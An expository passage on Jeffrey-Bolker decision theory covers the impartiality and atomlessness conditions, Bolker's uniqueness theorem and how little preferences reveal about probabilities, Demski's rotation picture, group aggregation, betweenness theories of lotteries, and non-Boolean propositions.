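Bolker seems to have had less confidence in impartiality than many who rely on his theorem. In notes for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, he compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually replaced to get other geometries. He also describes it as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The remark is awkward for the theory's supporters, who count the absence of artificial gambles as its main attraction. Impartiality still differs somewhat from assuming such gambles openly, though, since the agent ranks only propositions it considers possible.

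A Dutch-book argument might justify such conditions without circularity. Such arguments aim to show that an agent who violates a condition will accept a set of trades that is sure to lose. The post *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* takes this approach for agents that rank the propositions in a Boolean algebra. Its author calls the result the nicest justification of evidential decision theory he knows of, but he had not seen a complete justification of the common axioms of this kind.

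### Can a finite machine have an atomless algebra?

The assumption that propositions form a complete atomless algebra is false as a description of what a machine represents. A computer with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many propositions at any one time, and a finite algebra always has atoms because its propositions can't be divided indefinitely. Even unlimited memory wouldn't be enough, since a complete atomless algebra contains more propositions than there are sentences in any language.

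It also does real work in the theorem, because a finite ranking can satisfy averaging and impartiality and still fit no P and N. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only four possibilities, and an agent ranks their combinations in this order, from best to worst:

1. C
2. A or C
3. B or C
4. A, B or C
5. A, B, and every other combination not listed here, all tied
6. A, B or D
7. A or D
8. B or D
9. D

This ranking satisfies averaging for every pair of incompatible propositions. It also satisfies impartiality, because the agent never ranks "A or C" equally with "B or C", or "A or D" equally with "B or D", so the condition never applies. But no quotient produces this ranking. C is better than A and B, so "A or C" can rank above "B or C" only if A is less probable than B. But D is worse than A and B, so "A or D" can rank above "B or D" only if A is more probable than B.

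In an atomless algebra, this conflict would violate impartiality. The observer could find a part of B that ranks equally with A and ties with it in the test with C. Impartiality then requires that part to tie with A in the test with D too. The rest of B ranks above D, so adding it would put "B or D" above "A or D", but the agent ranks "A or D" higher.

Joyce defends atomlessness as a requirement on how a ranking could be extended. He argues that a rational agent needn't have opinions about infinitely many propositions, but it should be possible to add finer propositions to its ranking without violating the other conditions. He finds this kind of defence plausible for both atomlessness and completeness, the only two conditions in his extended version of Bolker's theorem that a ranking could violate and still have a representation. He doesn't think it works for Savage's constant acts, because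 an agent may reasonably regard those as impossible.

London and Mohseni similarly use the atomless algebra to describe an ideal agent that has considered every distinction. A bounded agent starts with a coarse part of that algebra. Their ideal agent may still have only finitely many acts, because it can consider finer distinctions about the world than it can act on.

If the finite ranking already comes from some P and N, we can extend it by adding a spinner to the release system's four rows. The spinner has no influence on the patch or the attack, and its result doesn't matter to the system. "The patch works" then splits into "the patch works and the spinner stops in the left half" and "the patch works and the spinner stops in the right half", and each part can be split again indefinitely. Each part keeps the desirability of the row it came from, and the extended ranking meets all of Bolker's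 conditions.

The converse also holds. If a finite ranking extends to a complete atomless algebra in a way that meets the conditions, Bolker's theorem gives P and N for the whole algebra, and these also fit the finite part. Requiring a finite machine's ranking to be extendible is therefore equivalent to requiring it to fit a quotient of measures, so Joyce's defence needs an independent reason why a rational ranking should be extendible.

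Another option is to begin with a finite theory. Davidson and Suppes (1956) developed one for experiments in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, because they wanted axioms closer to the circumstances in which people actually make decisions. An observer of a finite machine can also skip the axioms and look for P and N directly. If A ranks at least as high as B, then N(A) · P(B) ≥ N(B) · P(A), so a finite ranking gives a finite list of inequalities to solve.

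## How much do such preferences reveal about probabilities?

If a P and an N fit an agent's ranking, infinitely many other pairs usually fit it too. Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all of them.

### The uniqueness theorem

In the form Broome gives it, the theorem starts with a probability P and a signed measure N that fit a ranking of a complete atomless algebra. Another pair, P′ and N′, fits the same ranking exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

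N′ = aN + bP

P′ = cN + dP

and these conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking from turning upside down
- c · N(T) + d = 1, which gives the certain proposition T a probability of 1
- c · N(A) + d · P(A) > 0 for every possible proposition A, which keeps all probabilities positive

Dividing N′ by P′ gives the new desirability:

U′(A) = (a · U(A) + b) / (c · U(A) + d)

Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. The difference U′(A) − U′(B) equals (ad − bc) · (U(A) − U(B)) divided by the product of two positive numbers. So if ad − bc is positive, A is above B on the new scale exactly when it was above B on the old one.

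If c is 0, then d must be 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the unit and zero point of desirability change, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If c is not 0, the probabilities change too, unless the agent is indifferent between all propositions.

Broome simplifies the formulas by giving the certain proposition a desirability of 0 on both scales. Then b = 0 and d = 1, so P′ = P + cN. The second release table comes from applying this formula to the first, with c = 0.02.

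### One ranking, two orders of likelihood

Suppose exactly one of X, Y and Z is true. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and their utilities are 0, 1 and −2/3, so N is 0, 0.2 and −0.2. Adding half of N to P gives new probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If N stays the same, the new utilities are 0, 2/3 and −1. Here are all seven possible propositions, from best to worst:

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
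|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| X or Y | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y or Z | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X, Y or Z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X or Z | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.7 | −0.29 |
| Z | 0.3 | −0.67 | 0.2 | −1 |

Both columns of desirabilities rank the propositions in the same order, with the same three-way tie. But Z is more likely than Y under P, and less likely under P′.

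These seven comparisons reveal even less than that. If N is 0, 0.2 and −0.2 for X, Y and Z respectively, any positive probabilities for the three reproduce the order. The theorem applies only once we make the algebra atomless by adding an irrelevant spinner, as with the release system. The agent then also ranks propositions such as "Y, or X with the spinner in the left half", and with these extra comparisons only c is left to choose.

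Since 1 + cU must be positive for every desirability from −2/3 to 1, c must lie between −1 and 1.5. The probability of Y can therefore be anything between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of Z is 0.5 minus that of Y. The probability of X is exactly 0.5 whatever c is, because N(X) is 0. In general, preferences fix the probability of any proposition that ranks equally with the certain proposition.

The release system's ranking is also compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Its utilities run from −30 to 10, so c can lie anywhere between −0.1 and about 0.033. The chance of an attack if the patch is delayed was 25% in the first table, but it can be anything from just above 0 to just below 57%. The system's preferences therefore reveal little about how seriously it takes the threat.

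Gaps between utilities also lose their meaning. On the original scale, moving from X to Y is a bigger improvement than moving from Z to X (1 against 0.67), but on the new scale it is a smaller one (0.67 against 1). What survives is a ratio of ratios, which mathematicians call the cross-ratio. For four desirabilities p, q, r and s, it is

((p − r) · (q − s)) / ((p − s) · (q − r))

For Y, "X or Y", X and Z, in that order, this is 2 on both scales.

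Savage's theory avoids this freedom by having the agent rank far more options, but its probability is unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that infinitely many probabilities fit the same preferences without this assumption. Suppose rain and sun each have probability 0.5. We could raise the probability of rain to 0.8 and multiply all utilities in rain by 0.625, then lower the probability of sun to 0.2 and multiply all utilities in sun by 2.5. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so the ranking of acts does too.

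### Propositions as arrows

A simple picture shows why probability and utility can be traded against each other. We can draw each proposition A as an arrow from the origin to the point (P(A), N(A)). Its slope is N(A)/P(A), so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slopes. If A and B are incompatible, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". In the example, Y is the arrow (0.2, 0.2), Z is (0.3, −0.2), and "Y or Z" is (0.5, 0), which is flat.

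Vladimir Nesov described this picture in *Bayesian Utility* (2009). He assumed finitely many possibilities and chose the zero and unit of utility so that N was also positive and added up to 1. Preference then depends on two ordinary probability measures, P and N, and he called N "shouldness". He argued that nothing singles out P as the measure that represents belief, because the two measures can be mixed without changing the preference ranking.

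Even so, a ranking can rule out particular probabilities. Nesov considers an agent that finds a, b and c equally likely and prefers them in that order. The agent must prefer "a or c" to "b or c". An agent that ranks a, b and c the same way but prefers "b or c" to "a or c" can't consider all three equally likely. It could, however, give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and utilities of 10, 8 and 0. Then "a or c" has an expected utility of 2.5 and "b or c" about 5.3.

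Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, built on Nesov's idea by treating each agent's preferences as a single measure whose values are arrows. Abram Demski wrote up this version. The choice of axes is arbitrary, so we can stretch, slant or rotate the picture without changing the ranking, as long as we don't reflect it and every arrow still points to the right. Stretching it vertically changes the unit of utility. Rotating it, which Demski calls a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, changes the probabilities as well.

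He illustrates it with a traveller who can take a left or a right path, in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller doesn't yet know which path they will take, so all four combinations start with probability 0.25. Rotating the arrows anticlockwise by 30° and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives:

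| Path and world | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

After the rotation, going left is still the better option, with a value of 0.97 against 0.29 for going right (before, the values were 0.25 and −0.25). But the choice of path now looks like evidence about which world the traveller is in. The probability of being in Left World is 25% if they go left and 69% if they go right, whereas before the rotation it was 50% either way.

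### Objections to the rotation

One reader of Demski's example couldn't see how an act could become correlated with a fact it doesn't influence, and thought the picture might be a poor fit for decisions. Demski agreed that the correlation is strange but replied that it follows from the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. Another reader asked whether the probabilities weren't constrained, since the traveller considers the world independent of the path.

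That seems to be the right reply to the puzzle. In this example, the two are independent only when c is 0, so only the original probabilities match the traveller's opinion that they are independent. The rotation shows that the ranking doesn't contain this opinion, not that the traveller lacks it.

Bolker's theorem requires both the numerator and the denominator of the utility fraction to be additive. This answers other readers' suspicion that calling the denominator "probability" is arbitrary, since any ranking fits many utility functions and any utility can be written as a fraction. Cubing every desirability in the example, for instance, would preserve the order, but the cubes aren't the quotient of any two measures.

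A more sympathetic reader compared the rotation to a method in finance. Analysts price options with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give extra weight to bad outcomes, and then treat investors as if they didn't mind risk. This gives the same prices as using the analysts' real probabilities and assuming that investors dislike risk.

Demski later largely agreed with a reader who thought the picture was meant to convey an intuition rather than be a practical model of agents. He said that, in retrospect, much of the point was that an agent can have expected values for everything without having a utility function behind those expectations. This claim is more modest than the claim that belief and desire can't be separated, and the example supports it better.

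### Desirability without limits

One reader noticed that probability and utility aren't quite symmetrical, because probabilities can't be negative. All the arrows must therefore lie to the right of some line through the origin. Demski replied that there are usually several such lines, each giving different probabilities. But if some arrows come as close as we like to pointing straight up, and others to pointing straight down, only one line is possible.

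The ranking determines a unique probability when desirability has no upper or lower limit. The expression cU(A) + d must be positive for every A, and if U takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, only c = 0 meets this condition. Utility is then fixed apart from its unit and zero.

Most other theories can't allow unbounded utilities because of the St Petersburg paradox. If there are prizes of every size, we can combine them with suitable chances into a gamble with infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's agents never have to rank such a gamble, because they rank propositions, whose probabilities we can't choose.

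Desirability can also be unlimited without anything dramatic happening. Suppose a dial stops at a random number x between 0 and 1, and the result has utility log(x/(1 − x)), a function Broome uses to build one of his counterexamples. The proposition that the dial stops in the last millionth of its range has a desirability of only about 14.8, but the desirability grows without limit as that final range narrows.

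It is hard to tell whether an agent's desirabilities are unlimited. An agent with a best or worst proposition has limited desirabilities, but Broome notes that some agents with neither also have limited desirabilities. Jeffrey found a necessary and sufficient condition for unlimited desirabilities, which Broome calls "intuitively opaque". No finite set of choices could confirm that an agent meets this condition, because it concerns ever more extreme propositions.

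However, a wide range of desirabilities narrows down the probabilities nearly as well as an infinite one. If desirability ran from −14.8 to 14.8, c would have to lie between about −0.07 and 0.07, so the probability of a proposition with desirability 1 could change by at most about 7%. The observer would still need to know how the agent ranks some very unlikely propositions.

### Adding judgements of likelihood

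Joyce obtains a unique probability by using a likelihood ranking as well as a preference ranking. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* also describes agents using both rankings. There, an agent prefers X to Y if it would rather learn that X is true than that Y is.

In the example with X, Y and Z, one such judgement can be enough to determine c. If the agent considers Y and Z equally likely, then 0.2 + 0.2c = 0.3 − 0.2c, so c is 0.25 and both have probability 0.25. If it considers Z more likely than Y, c must be below 0.25. A complete likelihood ranking of an atomless algebra determines the probability by itself, if the ranking meets the conditions for being represented by a probability.

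The agent's preference ranking must also fit its likelihood ranking. Suppose A and B are equally good, C and D are equally good but worse than A and B, and A is incompatible with C, and B with D. If C and D are equally likely, Joyce's coherence condition requires the agent to prefer "A or C" to "B or D" exactly when it thinks A is more likely than B. An agent that judged Y more likely than X in the example would violate this condition, because its preferences imply a probability of 0.5 for X and less than 0.5 for Y.

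Joyce extends this result to suppositions, which he needs for causal decision theory. For each supposition, the agent's two rankings determine one probability and a utility scale whose unit and zero point are arbitrary. He then joins the scales by finding two levels at which propositions under different suppositions rank equally, as one could calibrate one thermometer against another at two temperatures. This works only if the scales overlap, directly or through a chain of other scales. Joyce adds that requirement "by fiat", because he thinks any exceptions would be very odd.

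This remedy relies on more than preferences. An observer needs some other way to learn what the agent thinks likely, and the likelihood ranking needs its own axioms. Joyce assumes that the preference and likelihood rankings are both complete, though he thinks the theory should eventually do without this assumption. He doesn't consider the reliance on beliefs a drawback, but it is one for anyone who hoped to derive belief from preference alone, because his theorem doesn't do that.

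### Adding conditional prospects

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, continues to use only preferences but has the agent rank more things. Besides ordinary propositions, the agent ranks conditional prospects such as "if there is an attack, the service keeps running". If the certain proposition has desirability 0, their value is

U(if A, then B) = P(A) · (U(A and B) − U(A))

The prospect makes a difference only if A is true, so its desirability is the gain from B multiplied by the probability of A. An observer who knows the three desirabilities can work out P(A). If an attack has desirability −20, an attack that leaves the service running has −5, and the conditional prospect has 3, then the gain is 15 and the probability of an attack is 3/15 = 0.2.

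Conditional prospects can distinguish between the two sets of numbers for X, Y and Z. One example is the conditional "if Z is false, then Y is true" and the ordinary proposition "Y, or X with the spinner in the left half". With the original numbers, the conditional is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.29), or about 0.5, and the proposition is worth 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. With the new numbers, the conditional is worth 0.33 and the proposition about 0.36. Because the two sets rank the prospects differently, the agent's preference between them would rule out one set.

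Bradley proves that if preferences over such prospects meet his conditions, they determine a unique probability and a utility that is fixed apart from its scale. He sees it as an advantage that his conditions, unlike impartiality or Savage's fourth postulate, depend little on expected utility theory.

But the conditions are demanding. There must be propositions that, like the result of a fair coin toss, are as likely to be true as false and make no difference to how much the agent wants anything else. For any two prospects, there must also be a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs. Desirability then has no upper limit, because a good prospect can be added to itself again and again, and a similar condition removes the lower limit. Bradley says that a more complicated proof could restrict this condition to a limited range.

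Bradley also requires "mitigation", which means that for any two propositions, the first has a more specific version exactly as desirable as the second. Joyce objects to a similar assumption in Peter Fishburn's theory, because if an asteroid is about to destroy all life on earth, nothing the agent could do would make up for it. Bradley admits that mitigation is a strong condition but says it only makes the proof easier and doesn't affect the result.

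Another drawback of Bradley's remedy is that it requires a non-Boolean logic for conditionals. Bradley accepts that the degree of belief in "if A, then B" should be the probability of B given A. David Lewis and others proved that this leads to contradictions if conditionals are ordinary propositions with ordinary probabilities. Bradley therefore gives conditionals a different logic and claims additive probabilities only for factual propositions. He also notes that choices reflect an agent's attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly. An observer who can't see those attitudes may find his remedy no easier to apply than Joyce's.

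### Groups that disagree about probabilities

The freedom in Bolker's theorem also matters when several agents' preferences are combined. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy expected utility theory, and society's ranking is Paretian, then social utility is the sum of individual utilities. A ranking is Paretian if it places two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and places one higher whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi assumed that everyone knew the same objective probabilities. In later proofs in the style of Savage, people can have their own probabilities, but such a social ranking can exist only if those probabilities agree.

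Broome shows that neither conclusion follows in Bolker's theory. In one of his examples, a dial is divided into quarters, and two people both give each quarter a probability of 0.25. The society's numbers are different:

| Quarter | First person's utility | Second person's utility | Social probability | Social utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
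| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0 |

If a proposition has desirability u for the first person and v for the second, its social desirability is 2(u + v)/(4 + u − v). This value rises with both u and v, so society's ranking is Paretian, and the ranking meets all of Bolker's conditions. Yet society's probability for the fourth quarter is three times its probability for the second, though both people's preferences are consistent with equal probabilities. No permitted transformation makes society's probabilities agree with both people's, and none turns social utility into the sum of the two people's utilities.

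Two further assumptions together rule out such cases. The first is that everyone's desirabilities are unlimited in both directions, which Broome thinks would be "a large coincidence". The second is that for any person and any proposition, there is another proposition that this person ranks equally with it and that everyone else ranks equally with the certain proposition. Broome finds this implausible. Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, and there would have to be something just as bad for one person that left everyone else indifferent. He gives counterexamples showing that neither assumption is enough alone.

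Under a much weaker assumption about how independently people's preferences vary, society's N is still a positively weighted sum of the individuals' Ns. Everyone also agrees on the probability of any proposition that they all rank equally with the certain proposition.

Broome had expected the wider choice of utility functions to make it easier to find ones that add up, but he found that it made it harder. He suspects that Harsanyi's conclusion may depend on having people and society rank causally impossible gambles, and he sees this as a reason to be cautious about the theorem.

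Demski suggests that agents could merge their preferences by averaging their arrows, though he says he hasn't worked this out in detail. Ranking propositions by the averaged arrows can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose the first agent gives both A and B a desirability of 0, and the second gives both a desirability of 1. The first agent's probabilities for A and B are 0.1 and 0.3, and the second's are 0.3 and 0.1. The average arrows are (0.2, 0.15) for A and (0.2, 0.05) for B. The group's desirability is then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so the group prefers A even though both agents are indifferent.

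## What representation remains if the impartiality condition is dropped?

All the freedom described so far lies in the choice of P and N. Impartiality guarantees that P and N exist, but Broome found the condition unsatisfactory and Bolker himself had doubts about it. The first stage of Bolker's proof uses only ordering, averaging and continuity, so its result holds without impartiality.

### Ranking by where a function crosses zero

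At that stage, Bolker obtains a function J(x, A) that is a signed measure for each x. For each proposition A, J increases with x and equals zero at exactly one x, which we can call A's score. The agent ranks propositions by their scores. When J is xP − N, the score is the desirability.

Any such function produces a ranking that averages. Suppose A and B are incompatible, A scores 5 and B scores 2. At x = 5, J is zero for A and positive for B, so it is positive for "A or B". At x = 2, J is zero for B and negative for A, so it is negative for "A or B". J for "A or B" must therefore cross zero between 2 and 5, and that crossing is the score of "A or B". If A and B both score 5, J is zero for both at x = 5, so it is also zero for "A or B". The argument doesn't depend on how J varies with x, as long as it increases.

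The ranking depends only on where J crosses zero, so multiplying J by a positive function of x leaves every score unchanged, provided the result still increases. The freedom in Bolker's uniqueness theorem is partly of this kind, since replacing P with P + cN amounts to dividing xP − N by 1 + cx and relabelling the scores. Bolker therefore asks whether the other values of J mean anything for decision theory. When J is xP − N, J(x, A) can naturally be read as what the agent would expect to gain from a contract that replaces whatever A brings with something of value x. But because rescaling changes the size of this gain, the ranking determines only whether it is positive, negative or zero.

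### A ranking that averages but is no quotient

To get a ranking that violates impartiality, we can let J depend on x in a more complicated way:

J(x, A) = x · W₁(A) + x³ · W₂(A) − N(A)

Here W₁ and W₂ are measures that are never negative, and N is again a signed measure. Let A, B, C and D be incompatible propositions with these values:

| Proposition | W₁ | W₂ | N | J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
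| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | x − 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1/7 | 1/7 | (x³ − 1)/7 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | x − 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5 | x − 5 | 5 |
| A or C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2x − 4 | 2 |
| B or C | 1 | 1/7 | 22/7 | x + x³/7 − 22/7 | 2 |
| A or D | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2x − 6 | 3 |
| B or D | 1 | 1/7 | 36/7 | x + x³/7 − 36/7 | 2.61 |

A and B rank equally, and "A or C" ties with "B or C". Impartiality then requires "A or D" to tie with "B or D", but their scores are 3 and about 2.61. (A spinner that splits all three measures in proportion would make the algebra atomless without changing these scores.)

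Every ranking that comes from a quotient of two measures is impartial, so no such quotient could represent this one.

We can still write each score as a weighted average, but B's weight depends on what B is combined with. Dividing J(x, B) by x − 1, the distance from B's score, gives a weight of (x² + x + 1)/7. When B combines with C, the score is 2 and B's weight is 1, the same as A's. When B combines with D, B's weight is about 1.49, and the score is the average of 1 and 5 with weights 1.49 and 1, or about 2.61. B therefore counts for more when the alternative is better. This weight can't be a probability, because an event's probability doesn't depend on what we combine it with.

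### Two dimensions or three

Bolker's test for impartiality, that the measures for different values of x are all combinations of the same two, has a geometric form: the measures span two dimensions. (This leaves aside an agent that is indifferent between everything.)

The example shows why impartiality holds if all the measures lie in a two-dimensional space. J is 0 for both A and B at x = 1, and 1 for both at x = 2, where the combinations with C tie. If every other measure were a linear combination of the measures for x = 1 and x = 2, it would also give A and B equal values, and no third proposition could separate them. At x = 3, however, J is 2 for A and 26/7 for B, so the measure for x = 3 needs a third dimension. The converse, that impartiality forces all the measures into two dimensions, is harder to prove, and Bolker calls the equivalence the heart of his argument.

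Only one probability fits the ranking when the combinations of P and N that are never negative are all multiples of it. If several fit, as with X, Y and Z, these combinations fill a two-dimensional region.

Bolker thinks averaging alone gives too little structure for decision theory, but suspects that something useful may lie between averaging and impartiality. He challenges decision theorists to find interesting rankings whose measures span three dimensions, and to find a condition like impartiality that guarantees three dimensions, or at least finitely many.

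### Theories of lotteries that keep betweenness

Economists had already weakened expected utility in a similar way for lotteries with stated chances, because of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 10/11, and the second requires it to be below 10/11.

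These preferences violate independence, which requires that the order of two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery at the same odds. They satisfy betweenness, which requires only that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them and that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as either.

Chew (1983), in *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean*, resolves the paradox with a theory that keeps betweenness. Each prize has a weight as well as a utility. If the prizes have chances p₁, p₂, …, weights a₁, a₂, … and utilities u₁, u₂, …, the value of the lottery is

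(p₁a₁u₁ + p₂a₂u₂ + …) / (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …)

Suppose winning nothing has weight 3 and the other prizes have weight 1, and $1 million has utility 0.85. The sure million is then worth 0.85 and the lottery about 0.84. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth about 0.036 and the 11% chance of $1 million about 0.034. In both choices, the option most people prefer has the higher value.

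Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, goes further and asks what follows from betweenness itself, along with ordering, monotonicity and a continuity condition. In Dekel's theory, the utility of a prize can depend on the value of the lottery that contains it. If the best prize has utility 1 and the worst has 0, the value v of a lottery is the solution of

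p₁ · u(w₁, v) + p₂ · u(w₂, v) + … = v

Because v appears on both sides, economists call this implicit expected utility. To explain it, Dekel draws all lotteries over three prizes as points in a triangle. Betweenness makes the sets of equally good lotteries straight lines. In ordinary expected utility theory these lines are parallel, but Dekel allows them to have different slopes. For each line, he imagines an expected utility maximizer whose lines are all parallel to that one, and uses that agent's utilities to evaluate the lotteries on it.

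This is very close to Bolker's general theorem. Subtracting the left side of the equation from v gives a function that is zero at the lottery's value. Dekel's uniqueness result is also similar, since the unit and zero of u can change with v, much as J can be rescaled separately for each x. Weighted utility corresponds to the two-dimensional case. Its indifference lines all meet at one point when extended beyond the triangle, unless they are parallel.

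*Axiomatic utility theories with the betweenness property* (Chew, 1989) also gives axioms for the whole class and for smaller classes within it. The difference from expected utility can matter in practice, for example in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Expected utility maximizers have a reason to bid what the item is worth to them, but Chew shows that this may not hold for bidders with more general betweenness preferences.

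### From lotteries to propositions

Any of these theories also yields a ranking of propositions. Given a proposition A, an agent with a probability P faces a lottery over the ways A can come true. The lottery for "A or B" is a mixture of the lotteries for A and B, with weights proportional to P(A) and P(B). So if the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy betweenness, its ranking of propositions satisfies averaging.

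With Chew's theory, the result is an ordinary Bolker quotient. The denominator sums probability times weight, and the numerator sums probability times weight times utility, so both are measures. Suppose an agent gives failure a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 3, and gives everything else a weight of 1. It ranks propositions exactly like an expected utility maximizer that gives failure a probability of 0.3/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25. An observer could tell the two agents apart by offering them lotteries with stated chances, but not from their rankings of propositions. A probability recovered with Bolker's theorem may therefore combine how likely the agent thinks an event is with how much weight the agent gives it.

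Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion leads to a ranking that isn't a quotient. In *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences* (2018), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva describe it as expected utility with one extra parameter, β. Outcomes worse than the lottery's own value count as disappointing, and their probabilities are multiplied by 1 + β before averaging. If β is 1, an even chance of utilities 0 and 10 is worth 5/(0.5 + 1), or about 3.33, instead of 5.

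Let an agent with β = 1 rank these propositions:

| Proposition | How it can come true | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Utility 5 with probability 0.2 | 5 |
| B | Utility 10 with probability 0.2, utility 0 with probability 0.1 | 5 |
| C | Utility 10 with probability 0.2 | 10 |
| D | Utility 0 with probability 0.1 | 0 |
| A or C | | 6.67 |
| B or C | | 6.67 |
| A or D | | 2.5 |
| B or D | | 3.33 |

Impartiality fails again, this time for a psychologically plausible reason. The outcome with utility 5 is a disappointment and counts double when combined with C, but is a relief and counts once when combined with D. Since 0 is always disappointing and 10 never is, B's outcomes keep the same weights in both combinations.

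With three levels of utility, as here, the measures span exactly three dimensions, and each additional level adds one more. This seems to be the kind of example Bolker asked for. The agent also has an ordinary additive probability, which it combines with its utilities in an unusual way. So the fact that an agent violates impartiality is not evidence that it lacks additive probabilities.

These scores are awkward to use because we have to solve an equation to find each one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an explicit formula for lotteries over money. For each possible v, we take the corresponding utility function and find the sure sum that it makes equivalent to the lottery. We then use the smallest of these sums if β is positive and the largest if β is negative. They also prove that a "smallest sum" formula with only finitely many utility functions can't satisfy betweenness unless the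 agent satisfies independence.

### How plausible is betweenness?

Dekel finds betweenness appealing as a standard of rationality. An agent that satisfies it never gains or loses by randomizing between equally good options. Games between agents that disliked such mixtures might have no equilibrium, and an agent that liked them could make a plan and then want to abandon it partway through. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* addresses the related charge that anyone who violates independence will be inconsistent over time and open to a series of bets that is sure to lose.

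Betweenness describes people's choices less well. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports widespread violations in experiments and rules out intransitive preferences as their source. The violations were less systematic when experimenters presented a mixture as a two-stage lottery, whose prizes are other lotteries. Averaging may therefore hold up better, because "A or B" looks more like a two-stage lottery than a single list of chances. But the subjects chose between gambles with stated odds, so the experiments don't directly test averaging for propositions.

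### The missing condition

The disappointment example meets only half of Bolker's challenge. The other half, finding a condition on the ranking itself that guarantees three dimensions, still seems to be unsolved.

*Vector Representation of Preferences on σ-Algebras and Fair Division* (Sagara 2018) studies rankings that depend on several measures at once, and applies them to dividing a cake among people who may value a second helping less than the first. Sagara proves that, under a continuity condition, a number calculated from the measures can represent such a ranking. Bolker's quotient and the three-measure example above both have this general form, since their scores depend only on the values of two or three measures. But Sagara's first axiom assumes that suitable measures exist, whereas Bolker wants to derive the number of measures from the ranking. Sagara also assumes monotonicity, under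 which a larger piece of cake is always better. Averaging rules this out, because adding a worse proposition to a better one lowers its rank.

### Propositions without the usual logic

Bolker's other challenge concerns the propositions themselves. In quantum mechanics, physicists represent propositions about a system by subspaces of a vector space, such as lines and planes through the origin. "And" is the overlap of two subspaces, "or" is the smallest subspace that contains both, and "not" is everything perpendicular to a subspace.

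These propositions violate the distributive law of Boolean algebra. If K, L and M are three different lines through the origin of a plane, then "L or M" is the whole plane, so "K and (L or M)" is K. But K meets L and M only at the origin, which represents the impossible proposition, so "(K and L) or (K and M)" is impossible.

Averaging still makes sense here, as Bolker notes, but it depends on which propositions count as incompatible. If any two different lines did, averaging would fail whenever three lines K, L and M in the same plane were ranked in that order, because the plane would have to rank both between K and L and between L and M. If only perpendicular subspaces count as incompatible, this problem disappears, and the quotient of two measures that are additive over perpendicular subspaces averages as before. Bolker asks whether a useful decision theory can be built on such propositions.

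Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory* develops a Savage-style representation of preferences using ortholattices, a class of structures that includes both Boolean algebras and the lattices of subspaces used in quantum mechanics. It defines a probability as a non-negative function whose values add up to 1 over the possible results of each measurement.

This definition makes probabilities additive in a Boolean algebra, but not in some ortholattices. In one of their examples, the events r and l are incompatible and "r or l" is certain. No single measurement has r and l as its two results, so r could have probability 0.3 and l 0.2, even though "r or l" has probability 1. Additivity holds in a narrower class of lattices that includes the subspace lattices of quantum mechanics.

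Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky prove that a likelihood ranking on a finite ortholattice comes from a measure if it meets a strong enough consistency condition. They also give a representation theorem for expected utility. An act consists of a measurement and a payoff for each result, and they assume that every act already has a numerical value. They require these values to rise with the payoffs, to add up when two acts use the same measurement, and to be consistent when one measurement is finer than another. Their agent ranks bets on measurements rather than propositions, so the theory doesn't settle which averaging rankings of subspaces come from a quotient.

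## When does a ranking of events by likelihood fit an additive probability?

A likelihood ranking on a finite ortholattice comes from a measure only if it meets a strong consistency condition. The same is true for the ordinary propositions of a Boolean algebra, although Bruno de Finetti expected weaker conditions to be enough. The question also matters for Joyce's theory, which uses a likelihood ranking to determine the probability that preferences leave undetermined.

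Likelihood rankings are attractive as data because comparisons of likelihood seem to be more reliable and more stable over time than numerical estimates (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023, *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*).

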